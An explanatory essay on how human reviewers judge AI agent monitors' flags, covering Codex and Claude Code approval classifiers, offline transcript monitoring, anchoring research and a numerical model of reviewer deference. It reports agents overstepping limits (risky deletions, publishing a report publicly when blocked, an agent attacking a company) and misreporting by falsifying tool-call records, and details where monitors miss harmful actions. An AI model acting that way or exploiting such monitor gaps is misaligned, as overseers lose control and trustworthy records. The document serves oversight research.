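# Do human reviewers judge an AI agent's action, or endorse the monitor's reason for flagging it?

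## What a human reviewer sees when a monitor flags or clears an agent action

An AI agent is a system, usually running on a large language model, that uses tools to take actions such as running commands on a computer, sending messages or changing files. People cannot watch every action, so the companies that build and use agents increasingly use a separate model, called a monitor, to check them. The monitor reads the agent's actions, and in some designs its reasoning too, then flags actions that look unacceptable and clears the rest. Many monitors also give a reason for each verdict, in a phrase or a few sentences. This reason may not reflect what produced the verdict, since a language model can settle on an answer and supply a plausible justification afterwards. A human reviewer then looks at some of the verdicts and confirms or overrides them.

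Companies count human review as a safeguard because monitors make mistakes and a person might catch them. Reviewers can only catch a mistake if they can reach a different answer from the monitor's, and how easily they can do that depends a good deal on what they see on the screen.

### One review, step by step

In an invented case, a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a nightly job keeps failing, and the agent proposes to upload the job's log file to an outside hosting firm's support desk. Two lines in the log look like access keys. The monitor flags the upload, with the stated reason that the file would leak credentials to a third party. The keys are in fact placeholders copied from the hosting firm's setup guide, and they don't give access to anything. This is a false flag, meaning a flag on an acceptable action.

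In another invented case, an agent is asked to free disk space on a shared server and proposes to delete a folder named "build_tmp". The monitor clears the deletion, giving the reason "temporary build files". The name suggests that, but the folder now holds live data because a colleague pointed a customer-facing service at it some months earlier. This is a false clear, which means the monitor cleared an unacceptable action.

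A filter determines which of the monitor's verdicts reach a reviewer. It can be a simple rule that sends every flag to the user, another model that sorts the flags first, or just the number of cases that a small team can read in a week. For each case that passes the filter, the reviewer sees some combination of the command, the transcript (the running record of what the user asked, what the agent did and what the tools returned), the verdict and perhaps the reason. In each of the two cases, the deciding fact may well be in none of these. The reviewer has to open the log and compare it with the setup guide to learn that the keys are dummies, and look inside the folder to learn what it holds. Both checks take a few minutes, whereas reading the reason, noticing that it fits the command and agreeing takes a few seconds.

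A reviewer is also much more likely to see a mistaken flag than a mistaken clear. Flags are meant to get attention, while a clear lets the work go on, and normally nobody looks at it unless the organisation samples cleared actions or requires a person to confirm certain actions, such as deletions. Sometimes the user does not learn that a model gave the permission. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents and found that the Claude chatbot, with a tool set to "Needs approval", sometimes approved an action itself without notifying the user. It once created an email draft this way, and the only trace the researchers found was a tag in the browser's developer console.

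### Review before the action runs

Some monitors can block an agent's action before it happens. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has one. Codex works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it may read files, write to certain folders and run local commands without asking permission. It needs permission for actions that reach further, such as a network call or a write to another folder. Users used to either approve each request themselves or turn the restrictions off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the alternative that OpenAI released in April 2026, in which a separate model answers the requests in the user's place.

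In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The monitor reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests instead of three. The proportions reportedly vary with the task and settings, but nearly all of the monitor's verdicts are approvals, and the user has no part in them.

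The invented deletion would go through this system without drawing attention. If the folder lay inside the agent's permitted workspace, the monitor would not check the command, because it checks only requests to cross the workspace boundary. If the folder lay outside, a mistaken approval would put the deletion among the 713. In tests on artificial cases of overeagerness, where the agent goes beyond what the user wanted and may do something irreversible, Trębacz and colleagues found that the monitor denied 90.3% and let roughly one in ten go ahead.

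The monitor's stated reason goes first to the agent. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the monitor reads a compact transcript and the exact request, without the agent's hidden reasoning, and returns a decision with a rationale. After a denial, Codex passes the rationale to the main agent and instructs it not to seek the same result through a workaround. The agent may continue only by a materially safer path; otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. In the three cases out of 10,000 that end with a question to the user, the question therefore comes from the agent that tried to take the action. The documentation doesn't specify whether the agent has to repeat the monitor's reason when it asks.

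Users can also open a list of recent denials with a command and approve one action for one retry. The retry still goes through the monitor, which receives the user's approval but can refuse again where the policy does not let users overrule it. OpenAI does not specify whether the list displays the monitor's rationale. *Add Smart Approvals guardian review across core, app-server, and TUI* (charley-oai, 2026), a change to Codex from the month before the release, gave the notices that Codex sends to other programs an optional field for the rationale, beside a risk score and a risk level. An interface could therefore show users the reason, but the field is not evidence that any interface does, and the developer marked the format as unstable.

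Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a comparable arrangement called auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Anthropic calls the monitor a classifier, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its two passes. The first pass gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second pass runs only if the first would block the action. It reviews the same material, reasoning step by step, and either upholds or lifts the block. Most of the classifier's clears therefore have no stated reason. If it had cleared the invented deletion on the first pass, a person who later sampled that verdict would see the command and the user's request but no explanation.

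Anthropic tested the two passes together on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and let through 17% of the overeager ones, though the second figure is rough because the set is small. In most of the misses, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

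In auto mode, Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from the classifier's input so that a persuasive account of why an action is safe cannot lead to a bad decision. When the engineers put the agent's messages and the tool outputs back in, the classifier did worse on the overeager cases. They restored both at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of the prose, and it concerns a model rather than a person. But the monitor's justification might similarly distort a human reviewer's judgement through anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by the first view one sees.

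Anthropic's documentation is more definite than OpenAI's about what the human sees. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, in most sessions this is just the name of the rule that the action matched. The user gets a notice with the same name in brackets, for instance "[Data Exfiltration]". According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the user can then open a list of denials, read the blocked command and mark it for a retry. A separate command prints the full wording of the rule. The reason the reviewer sees is therefore a label that doesn't explain how the rule applies to the action.

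For the log file, the user would see a notice about data exfiltration and the text of the upload command, but not which lines looked like keys. The classifier may not have identified those lines either. In the design that Anthropic's engineers describe, it never reads tool output, so it could have judged the upload by its destination without seeing the log's contents. A user who opens the file would then have information that the monitor lacked. To go ahead with the upload, the user would still have to leave auto mode or run the command by hand, because Anthropic treats data exfiltration as a category that the classifier should never approve, whatever the user intends.

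The label is also the same whether the block is right or wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which auto mode stopped an agent from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. That block was right, but the notice about it could look identical to the one about the harmless log file, apart from the command.

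### Review of transcripts afterwards

Other monitors check what an agent has already done. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how AI companies apply this to the agents that their own staff use. Monitors go through the transcripts and flag suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide how to respond. By this point nobody can prevent the action, because the log file has already been sent outside the company and the folder has been deleted. A reviewer who overrides the flag closes the case, and one who confirms it starts an investigation or tightens a control.

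Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. Human review has not grown to match. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which draws on the companies' voluntary reports, reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in two thousand. Only one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, so people look at about 0.0001% of agent activity, or less. The same work reports that 0.001 to 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding runs are escalated for review.

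These 50 cases are unlikely to be a random sample. Other AI agents often screen the monitor's flags before a person sees them, and can discard flagged transcripts. This screening might correctly remove a false flag like the log upload, but it might also remove a sound one. A case that gets through may reach the reviewer with two models' assessments attached.

The record behind those opinions has its own weaknesses. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), developers often run cheaper monitors over most of the traffic and keep stronger ones for riskier work, and they do not disclose what share of internal agent activity they monitor. The paper cites the case in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and the agents had learned to falsify their tool calls, so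 the recorded commands no longer matched what they had done. A reviewer who ignores the stated reason and reads the transcript has a better basis for judgment than one who does not, but the transcript may be incomplete or false.

GovAI's summary does not say whether these reviewers see the monitor's reason. It covers what the reviewers decide but not how the case is presented to them, and the published counts of flags and reviews don't show this either. It would be natural for Anthropic and OpenAI to pass the reason along, since a long transcript is slow to read and a sentence about where the problem lies saves time, but this is a guess about their practice. As far as GovAI is aware, they are the only companies that have published anything on their offline monitoring.

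GovAI criticizes how Anthropic and OpenAI measure their monitoring. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags these, but not how often they get through the later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees had flagged independently, which proves little if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of synthetic attacks that reaches human review and the share of those that reviewers escalate.

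### What a confirmation records

The last of those figures would show whether reviewers act on sound flags, but not how they decide to. Suppose the monitor has flagged a real leak of credentials. One reviewer opens the file, tests whether the keys are live and confirms the flag. Another reads the words "leak credentials", finds them plausible and confirms it too. Their log entries are identical, but only the first reviewer has made a judgement. The second has given an endorsement, which is a confirmation without any assessment that could have led to the opposite decision.

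Companies already use records of user approvals. Trębacz and colleagues measured how usable Auto-review was by comparing its approvals with requests that users had approved. In the same article, they warn that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because of fatigue or lack of expertise. Anthropic interprets a 97% approval rate for manual prompts as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it grants that most of the prompts were probably for safe commands. A high rate of agreement is about as consistent with attentive reviewers and a good monitor as it is with inattentive reviewers.

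Judging the action and endorsing the monitor's reason lead to different decisions when the monitor is wrong. A reviewer who opens the log file can release the upload, and one who looks in the folder can save the data, but a reviewer who only endorses the monitor's reasons will repeat both errors. Repeating an error doesn't prove that a reviewer only endorsed the reason, because a careful reviewer can look at the placeholder keys and mistake them for real ones. Still, a stated reason could do the most damage when the monitor is wrong, if reading "leak credentials" or "temporary build files" is enough to keep the reviewer from opening the file or the folder.

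## Why a stated reason can shift a reviewer's judgement

Psychologists proposed explanations for this kind of effect long before there were AI agents to review. Most of their experiments involve tasks unlike a reviewer's, such as guessing the height of a monument or letting a stranger go first at a copying machine. But each explanation makes a prediction about the false flag on the harmless log file, and the predictions differ enough for an experiment to distinguish between many of the explanations.

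### The pull of a first answer

People's estimates move towards a number they have just considered, even an arbitrary one. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which a wheel of fortune produced a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than this number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people whose number was 10, and 45 among people whose number was 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this form of anchoring to people starting from the number they are given and not adjusting far enough away from it.

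A reviewer who behaved this way would start from the monitor's verdict that the log upload was "unacceptable". They would grow less suspicious as they found reassuring facts, but would stop adjusting their judgement while still suspicious enough to confirm the flag. The stated reason would matter little, because the verdict alone sets the starting point.

Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, argued that the content of people's thoughts plays a larger part in anchoring. They pointed out that adjustment explains little when the anchor is a plausible answer, since people then have no reason to move away from it. Their alternative, selective accessibility, is that people answer the comparison question by testing the possibility that the anchor is correct. This brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, which people then recall more easily when they make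 their own estimate.

An anchoring experiment tested this idea on 32 students at the University of Würzburg. Some students said whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, while others compared it with 25 metres. The rest answered similar questions about its width or about Cologne Cathedral. The instructions said that these values, the anchors, were random. When the students then estimated the same dimension, the high and low anchors pushed their estimates 1.75 standard deviations apart. When they estimated a different dimension, such as width after a question about height, the gap was only 0.24 standard deviations. If the anchor worked just by making people think of a number, it should have shifted both estimates.

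For the log file, selective accessibility predicts a one-sided search. After reading "leak credentials", the reviewer looks for signs of a leak and finds two lines that look like keys and an address outside the company. The same two strings appear in the hosting firm's setup guide, but the reviewer may never think of this because it does not fit with a leak. The stated reason should have much less effect on how the reviewer judges unrelated matters, such as whether the upload would slow down the server.

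Anchoring is well established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at about 0.8 standard deviations, and the effect remains large after correction for publication bias. The analysis also links incentives to weaker or absent effects, contrary to Tversky and Kahneman's early finding.

The explanations of anchoring have fared worse. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce a finding from *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, one of the studies behind Strack and Mussweiler's selective accessibility account. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, regard that account as falsified. They also tested the older idea that people start at the anchor and adjust too little, which predicts that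 people with less time to adjust will stay closer to the anchor. Time pressure made no such difference in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. One result favours selective accessibility. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that the effect shrank when experts listed arguments against the anchor, but those arguments may simply have persuaded the experts that the anchor was wrong.

Applying anchoring research to a monitor's reason goes a step beyond the evidence. A classic anchor is a number, and Tversky and Kahneman tied adjustment from an anchor to numerical prediction, whereas a monitor's reason is a verbal argument about a case. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use the term more broadly, writing that anchoring bias makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. There is some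 research on anchors without numbers. Röseler and colleagues mention an experiment that used semantic anchors, in which people inferred the feelings of characters in stories.

The reviewer chooses between confirming and overriding rather than giving a number. In one of Röseler and colleagues' studies, people chose between two options about the letters in a grid, and anchoring disappeared. This was a simple visual task in a laboratory, so it doesn't prove that reviewers are immune to anchoring, but it is a good reason not to assume that the large effects on numerical estimates would appear in a reviewer's decisions.

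### Explaining a claim to oneself

Research on explanation is closer to the reviewer's task in one respect, because a monitor's reason is a short explanation. In the usual experiment, as Hirt and Markman describe it, participants imagine or explain how a hypothetical outcome might happen, then rate how likely it is. They consistently rate it as more likely than people who were not asked to explain it do.

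Koehler reviewed this work in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and argued that the effect arises because people temporarily assume the hypothesis is true and assess how plausibly it accounts for the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what information they look for. As a result, they become more confident in the hypothesis and less confident in alternatives that may be just as good.

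A reviewer can easily follow the same steps with the log file. If the upload would leak credentials, the log should show strings that look like keys and an outside recipient, and it shows both. But it would also show both if someone had copied placeholder keys from the hosting firm's guide. The reviewer has considered only the first hypothesis, so only that one seems more likely because it fits the log. Koehler's account implies that the harm comes from temporarily treating the monitor's claim as true. A reviewer who reads "leak credentials" and immediately asks what else the strings could be should therefore show little of the effect.

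The participants in these studies produced explanations themselves, while the reviewer receives one from a monitor and can doubt its source. Tešić and Hahn write that research consistently shows that explaining an event increases confidence in it, and that some features, such as simplicity, make an explanation easier to believe. But they cite Koehler's review among their sources for this, so part of the support comes from explanations that people generated themselves. If a company asked its reviewers to write down why a flag was right before they confirmed it, they would be doing much the same task as Koehler's participants.

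### Reasons with nothing in them

A more radical possibility is that people respond to the presence of a reason, almost regardless of its content. This idea goes back to *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard either a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copier.

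When the favour was small, meaning that the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, 60% agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty reason and 94% when given the real one. When the favour was large, 24% agreed whether they were given no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when given the real reason. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script of agreeing to a favour when given any reason, and think about the reason only when agreeing would take some effort.

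The evidence from this famous experiment is weak. Gelman recalculated its results in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). The 33-point gain from an empty reason for small favours comes from two groups of 15 people and has a standard error of 14 points. Across small and large favours together, the gain is 12.5 points with a standard error of 11. The claim that empty reasons work for small favours but fail for large ones depends on a difference of 33 points with a standard error of 19, which chance could plausibly explain.

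Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the copier set-up with other reasons and did not get the original result. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were listening to the content. This was a partial replication, because her conditions and wording differed from the original. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one many later writers have drawn from the original study. One of Gelman's examples is Kahneman, who wrote that almost any statement in the form of an explanation was accepted, although three-quarters of the people given the empty reason refused when the favour was large.

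If the original result holds at all, confirming the false flag probably counts as a "small favour", because confirming is much quicker than checking. Reviewers should then confirm more often when the notice says only that the upload "was flagged because it violates policy" than when it gives no reason. The comparison has limits, since people at a copier may also say yes out of politeness, which a reviewer doesn't owe to a monitor.

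Tversky and Kahneman described a case in which an uninformative description changed people's judgement, with no politeness involved. They told people that a group consisted of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, or the reverse, and asked how likely it was that a member of the group was an engineer. Without further information, people answered 70% or 30% accordingly. Then they read about "Dick", who is 30, married, able and well liked by his colleagues. The description gives no hint about his profession, but people who read it put the probability at 50%, whatever the make-up of the group. Similarly, a reviewer may know from experience that most flags on log uploads are false. An uninformative reason could lead them to ignore that experience and treat the flag as equally likely to be right or wrong. It could also make a reviewer doubt a kind of flag that is nearly always right.

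### When checking costs more than it seems worth

A reviewer may confirm a false flag without any of these biases, having decided that opening the file isn't worth the trouble. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong, is a strategic choice. On this account, people weigh the effort and time a task demands against the reward for a right answer, perhaps without noticing, and compare the result with the effortless option of relying on the AI.

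A simplified version for the reviewer needs three quantities. Let p be the probability that the monitor is wrong, L the loss if the reviewer repeats its mistake, and c the cost of a check. If a check always settles the matter, it is worth making when

p × L > c.

Suppose comparing the log with the setup guide takes four minutes, one in twenty flags of this kind is false, and a wrongly blocked upload wastes half an hour of the developer's time. The check then saves a minute and a half on average, so a reviewer who cares only about time will confirm the flag without checking. For the deletion of "build_tmp", suppose only one in a hundred decisions to clear such an action is wrong, but a mistake means 100 hours of recovery work. Looking inside the folder then saves an hour on average and is clearly worthwhile. The reviewer may not see it that way if somebody else would have to do the recovery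 work, because in this theory reviewers act on the downsides and benefits they perceive.

A stated reason can affect this calculation in two opposite ways. It may make the monitor seem competent, which lowers the reviewer's estimate of p and discourages checking. It may also make checking easier. "Would leak credentials" helps little, but "lines 212 and 213 look like access keys" lets the reviewer go straight to the two strings and search for them in the guide. Vasconcelos and colleagues accordingly predict that explanations reduce overreliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to understand, and they report that maze experiments supported both predictions. They suspect that explanations made no difference in many earlier experiments because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

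The theory also offers an explanation of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It may also overlap with anchoring. Röseler and colleagues cite work by Lieder and others in which people relied more heavily on numerical anchors when their time was costly, but doubt whether such an unusual set-up measured anchoring at all.

### Telling the explanations apart

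A reviewer can also move towards the monitor's view for better reasons than these. "Would leak credentials to a third party" is a relevant claim from a source that may often be right, and a reviewer who changes their mind because of it has been open to persuasion. Or the stated reason may only direct the reviewer's attention to the two suspicious lines and away from the setup guide. Anchoring, in the strict sense, is any influence the verdict and the reason have beyond the weight they deserve as evidence.

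Three comparisons would help to separate these possibilities. An experimenter could show the monitor's output either before or after reviewers have inspected the action, show some of them the verdict without a reason, and give others an empty reason. The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Output comes before or after inspection | Verdict without a reason | Empty reason |
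|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the verdict | Stronger pull if before | Nearly the full effect | Adds nothing |
| Explaining the claim to oneself | Stronger pull if before | Weaker, unless reviewers invent a reason | Adds little |
| Response to the form of a reason | No clear prediction | Weaker | Works about as well as a real reason |
| Cost of checking | Little pull if after, because the checking is done | Depends on the monitor's reputation | Adds nothing, unless the monitor seems more competent |
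| Persuasion | Similar pull either way | Weaker than with a good reason | Adds nothing |
| Directed attention | Stronger pull if before | Little effect | Adds nothing |

In the order test, a weaker effect of the flag after inspection does not by itself demonstrate anchoring, because reviewers who have already found the setup guide have better evidence and ought to give the flag less weight. To isolate the effect of order, all reviewers would have to read the same files and see the same verdict and reason, with only the sequence changed. If good evidence is persuading reviewers, both groups should then reach the same decision on average.

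Varying the order also can't distinguish anchoring from directed attention. To do so, an experimenter could record which files and lines the reviewers open, or highlight the two key-like lines without making any claim about them. If highlighting alone produces as many mistaken confirmations as the full reason, the argument itself contributes little. The distinction matters in practice because directed attention could help if the monitor also pointed to the setup guide, whereas a reviewer anchored on the verdict might look at the guide and still lean towards confirming the flag.

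### When following the monitor is sensible

Any movement towards the wheel of fortune's number is a mistake because the number is unrelated to the United Nations, but a monitor's verdict is evidence that a reviewer would be wrong to ignore. If 95 out of 100 flags are sound and a reviewer working alone would judge only 85 of those 100 cases correctly, confirming every flag gives better results than unaided judgement. Some ordinary anchoring may also be a sensible use of information, since *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* associates random numbers with weaker effects.

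Reviewers defer too much when they trust the monitor more than its record on that kind of case justifies. A monitor that is right about 95% of all flags might be right about only half of those that involve strings resembling keys, so the overall figure would be a poor guide to the log file. Reviewers can allow for this only if someone tells them, or if they later learn which of their confirmations were wrong.

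A reviewer also gives the stated reason too much weight by counting it as a second opinion. The same model normally produces the verdict and the reason from the same material, so their agreement is not further evidence for the flag. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people are very confident in predictions based on redundant information, although independent information would make the predictions more accurate. A reviewer who feels surer of the flag because the explanation matches it may be making this mistake. The explanation deserves extra weight only if it contains something the reviewer can check, such as the line numbers of the supposed keys. Once the reviewer has found the same two strings in the public setup guide, the monitor's general accuracy is no longer a good reason to confirm the flag.

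## What human review adds when the reviewer follows the monitor

Each time a reviewer adopts the monitor's verdict without examining the action, they lose a chance to catch one of the monitor's mistakes. A simple numerical model shows how quickly these lost chances add up. Its numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning, not to estimate what happens at any company.

### A model with invented numbers

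Suppose an organisation's agents take 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A respectable monitor flags 90 of the harmful actions (90%) and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones (2%). False flags still outnumber true ones by more than two to one, because harmless actions are so much more common.

A reviewer then decides on all 288 flags. When judging independently, from the action and its context, the reviewer confirms 85% of the true flags and 20% of the false ones. Let q be the share of cases in which the reviewer adopts the monitor's verdict unexamined, which for a flag always means confirming it. In the other cases, the reviewer judges independently. The expected number of false flags that the reviewer confirms is then

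198 × (q + 0.2(1 − q)),

and the expected number of true flags is

90 × (q + 0.85(1 − q)).

| | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flags confirmed, of 198 | 40 | 119 | 182 |
| True flags confirmed, of 90 | 77 | 83 | 89 |
| Share of confirmed flags that are true | 66% | 41% | 33% |
| Share of all flags confirmed | 40% | 70% | 94% |

A reviewer who adopts the monitor's verdict nine times in ten confirms nearly all the false flags, including most cases like the harmless log upload. That reviewer also confirms more of the true flags than an independent reviewer does. An organisation that checked only whether its reviewers confirmed true flags would therefore mistake endorsement of the monitor for better review.

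The reviewer's power to separate true flags from false ones is the difference between the two confirmation rates:

(q + 0.85(1 − q)) − (q + 0.2(1 − q)) = 0.65(1 − q).

This falls from 65 percentage points to 32.5 when the reviewer adopts half the monitor's verdicts, and to 6.5 when the reviewer adopts 90% of them. When the reviewer adopts all of them (q = 1), it is zero, and the organisation would get the same decisions by acting on the flags directly.

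Endorsing the monitor's flags can still be the better policy. Raising q from 0 to 0.9 stops about 12 more harmful actions and blocks about 143 more harmless ones, or roughly 12 harmless actions blocked for each extra harmful one stopped. If letting a harmful action through is more than 12 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the organisation does better to confirm every flag than to rely on this reviewer's judgement. But then it doesn't need the reviewer at this stage, and it would be a mistake to count the review as a second safeguard.

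Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, propose a measure of the person's share in such a decision. They take the uncertainty about the person's choice that remains once the machine's verdict is known, and divide it by the uncertainty beforehand. The result is 0 if the verdict fixes the choice and 1 if the choice is unrelated to the verdict. A share of 0 means that the person contributes nothing, but a high share doesn't mean that the person contributes anything useful, since a reviewer who tossed a coin would score 1.

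The model also assumes that the reviewer defers equally often on true and false flags. A good stated reason might change this by helping the reviewer recognise which flags are safe to accept. Suppose the reviewer accepts 90% of true flags without examining them, but only 50% of false ones. The reviewer's power to separate true flags from false ones is then 38.5 points, compared with 6.5 points when the reviewer accepts 90% of both unexamined. A reason that sounds equally convincing for true and false flags would not help in this way.

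The monitor also clears 9,712 actions, and 10 of these are harmful, like the deletion of the live data in "build_tmp". Suppose that the organisation has a person look at every cleared action, and that an independent reviewer misses 15% of the harmful ones. The expected number of false clears that get past the reviewer is

10 × (q + 0.15(1 − q)),

which comes to 1.5 at q = 0, 5.75 at q = 0.5 and 9.15 at q = 0.9. Reviewing every clear would defeat the purpose of having a monitor, however. If the organisation draws a random sample of 100 clears instead, the sample will contain a false clear only about one time in ten, whatever the value of q.

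### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer who does examine the action can still endorse the monitor by misjudging how much evidence its output adds. In the model, 90 of 288 flagged actions are harmful, so the probability of harm given a flag alone is 31%. Suppose an independent reviewer then reads the action and thinks it looks harmless. Such a reviewer has this impression of 13.5 of the harmful flagged actions and 158.4 of the harmless ones, so the probability of harm drops to 13.5 in 171.9, or about 8%.

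The reviewer then reads the stated reason, "would leak credentials", and treats it as a second flag from an unrelated monitor with the same record. The monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones, so a second flag would be 45 times as likely for a harmful action as for a harmless one. Multiplying the odds of 13.5 to 158.4 by 45 gives 607.5 to 158.4, or a probability of about 79%. The reviewer, who had thought the upload was probably safe, now confirms the flag without having learned anything new about the upload.

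The arithmetic would be correct if a second monitor had flagged the action and its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's. If the two monitors are built on similar models, their mistakes are probably related. Suppose the second one repeats 95% of the first one's true flags and half of its false flags. Its agreement then raises the probability of harm from 8% to only 14%. A reviewer who sees two models' assessments of a flagged action would need to know how often the models make the same mistake.

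The reviewer's own impression can also repeat the monitor's mistake, because the same evidence can mislead both. The two strings in the log file, for example, look like access keys. Suppose a reviewer knows from experience that they wrongly suspect only 5% of ordinary harmless actions. If they use that rate when they find a flagged action suspicious, they will conclude that harm is 89% likely. But flagged actions tend to look bad, and in the model the reviewer wrongly suspects 20% of the harmless ones, so the correct probability is 66%.

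In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) mathematically model this error, which economists call correlation neglect. In their model, a person and an AI system have overlapping information, but the person treats the AI's advice as independent of what they already know. The advice helps if its new information improves the person's decisions more than double counting the shared information worsens them. When the overlap is small, the person still benefits. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, so it would be better to withhold its advice until the AI improves. When the overlap is large, the best arrangement is always for either the person or the AI to decide alone.

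This theorem is about people who neglect the overlap completely, and actual people are less consistent. Amin and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and others in which AI predictions worsened radiologists' diagnoses in some circumstances. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports that the same researchers found that radiologists both ignored the dependence between the AI's evidence and their own and gave the AI's advice too little weight compared with their initial view. Double counting pushes a person towards the advice, but underweighting pushes them away from it, so reviewers who double count won't necessarily defer too much.

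In their own experiment, Kovach and colleagues asked 377 US residents to look at photographs of faces and estimate the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then gave one of two recommendations, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. Across 60,252 pairs of answers from before and after the recommendation, participants moved towards the AI's recommendation by an average of 7 percentage points. They moved most when it contradicted a confident first answer, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. The pattern was the same whether or not the researchers had told them how accurate the AI was.

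These participants changed their answers most when they were in a position like that of a reviewer who feels sure that the log upload is harmless and then sees the flag. However, the average shift was far smaller than the jump from 8% to 79%, and the assistant gave no reasons. The participants also did not revise their beliefs as Bayes' rule would suggest, and two other models of belief revision fitted their answers better than a flexible version of the rule did. The calculations above therefore show how much the evidence should change a reviewer's belief, but they do not predict how the reviewer will respond.

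### Why flags and clears deserve different responses

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes a judge's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity is how well the judge can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The criterion is how much evidence of harm the judge requires before calling an action harmful. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that overseers must first be able to detect the relevant cues, which a badly designed interface or a lack of time can prevent. A reviewer whose screen omits the hosting firm's setup guide has this problem.

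A good reviewer requires stronger evidence to call an action harmful after the monitor clears it than after the monitor flags it. Their criterion is how many times as likely the evidence must be for a harmful action as for a harmless one before they call the action harmful. Douer and Meyer give a formula for the best criterion. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it equals the number of harmless actions for every harmful one among the cases in question. In the model, this is 2.2 for a flagged action, 99 for an action without a verdict and 970 for a cleared one, so the reviewer should demand evidence hundreds of times stronger after a clear than after a flag.

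Endorsing the monitor's verdicts without examining them does more damage than lowering the criterion for confirming a flag. Suppose the independent reviewer lowers their criterion until they confirm 92.5% of true flags. If they still examine every case and their sensitivity is unchanged, the standard version of the theory implies that they will also confirm about 33% of false flags. A reviewer who adopts half the verdicts unexamined also confirms 92.5% of true flags, but confirms 60% of false ones. An organisation can tell the two reviewers apart only by checking how often they confirm false flags.

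Research on alarms distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is refraining from precautions while it stays silent. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, analyses them as distinct forms of response. For a reviewer, compliance corresponds to confirming flags and reliance to trusting clears. In the model, only 31% of flags are right, compared with 99.9% of clears, so a reviewer could sensibly check every flag and very few clears. But when a false clear does reach the reviewer, they have good reason to expect nothing wrong.

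False alarms are also easier to notice than missed dangers, because they interrupt people, who can often see the mistake as soon as they look. A developer whose harmless upload is stuck will probably complain, but people may never connect the loss of the customer data with the monitor's decision to clear the deletion.

### When false alarms lead to dismissal

Because 198 of 288 flags were false, a reviewer might come to ignore the monitor instead of following it. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the high number of false alarms in safety-related workplaces to designers who set thresholds low to miss as few dangers as possible. After many false alarms, operators trust the system less and respond more slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

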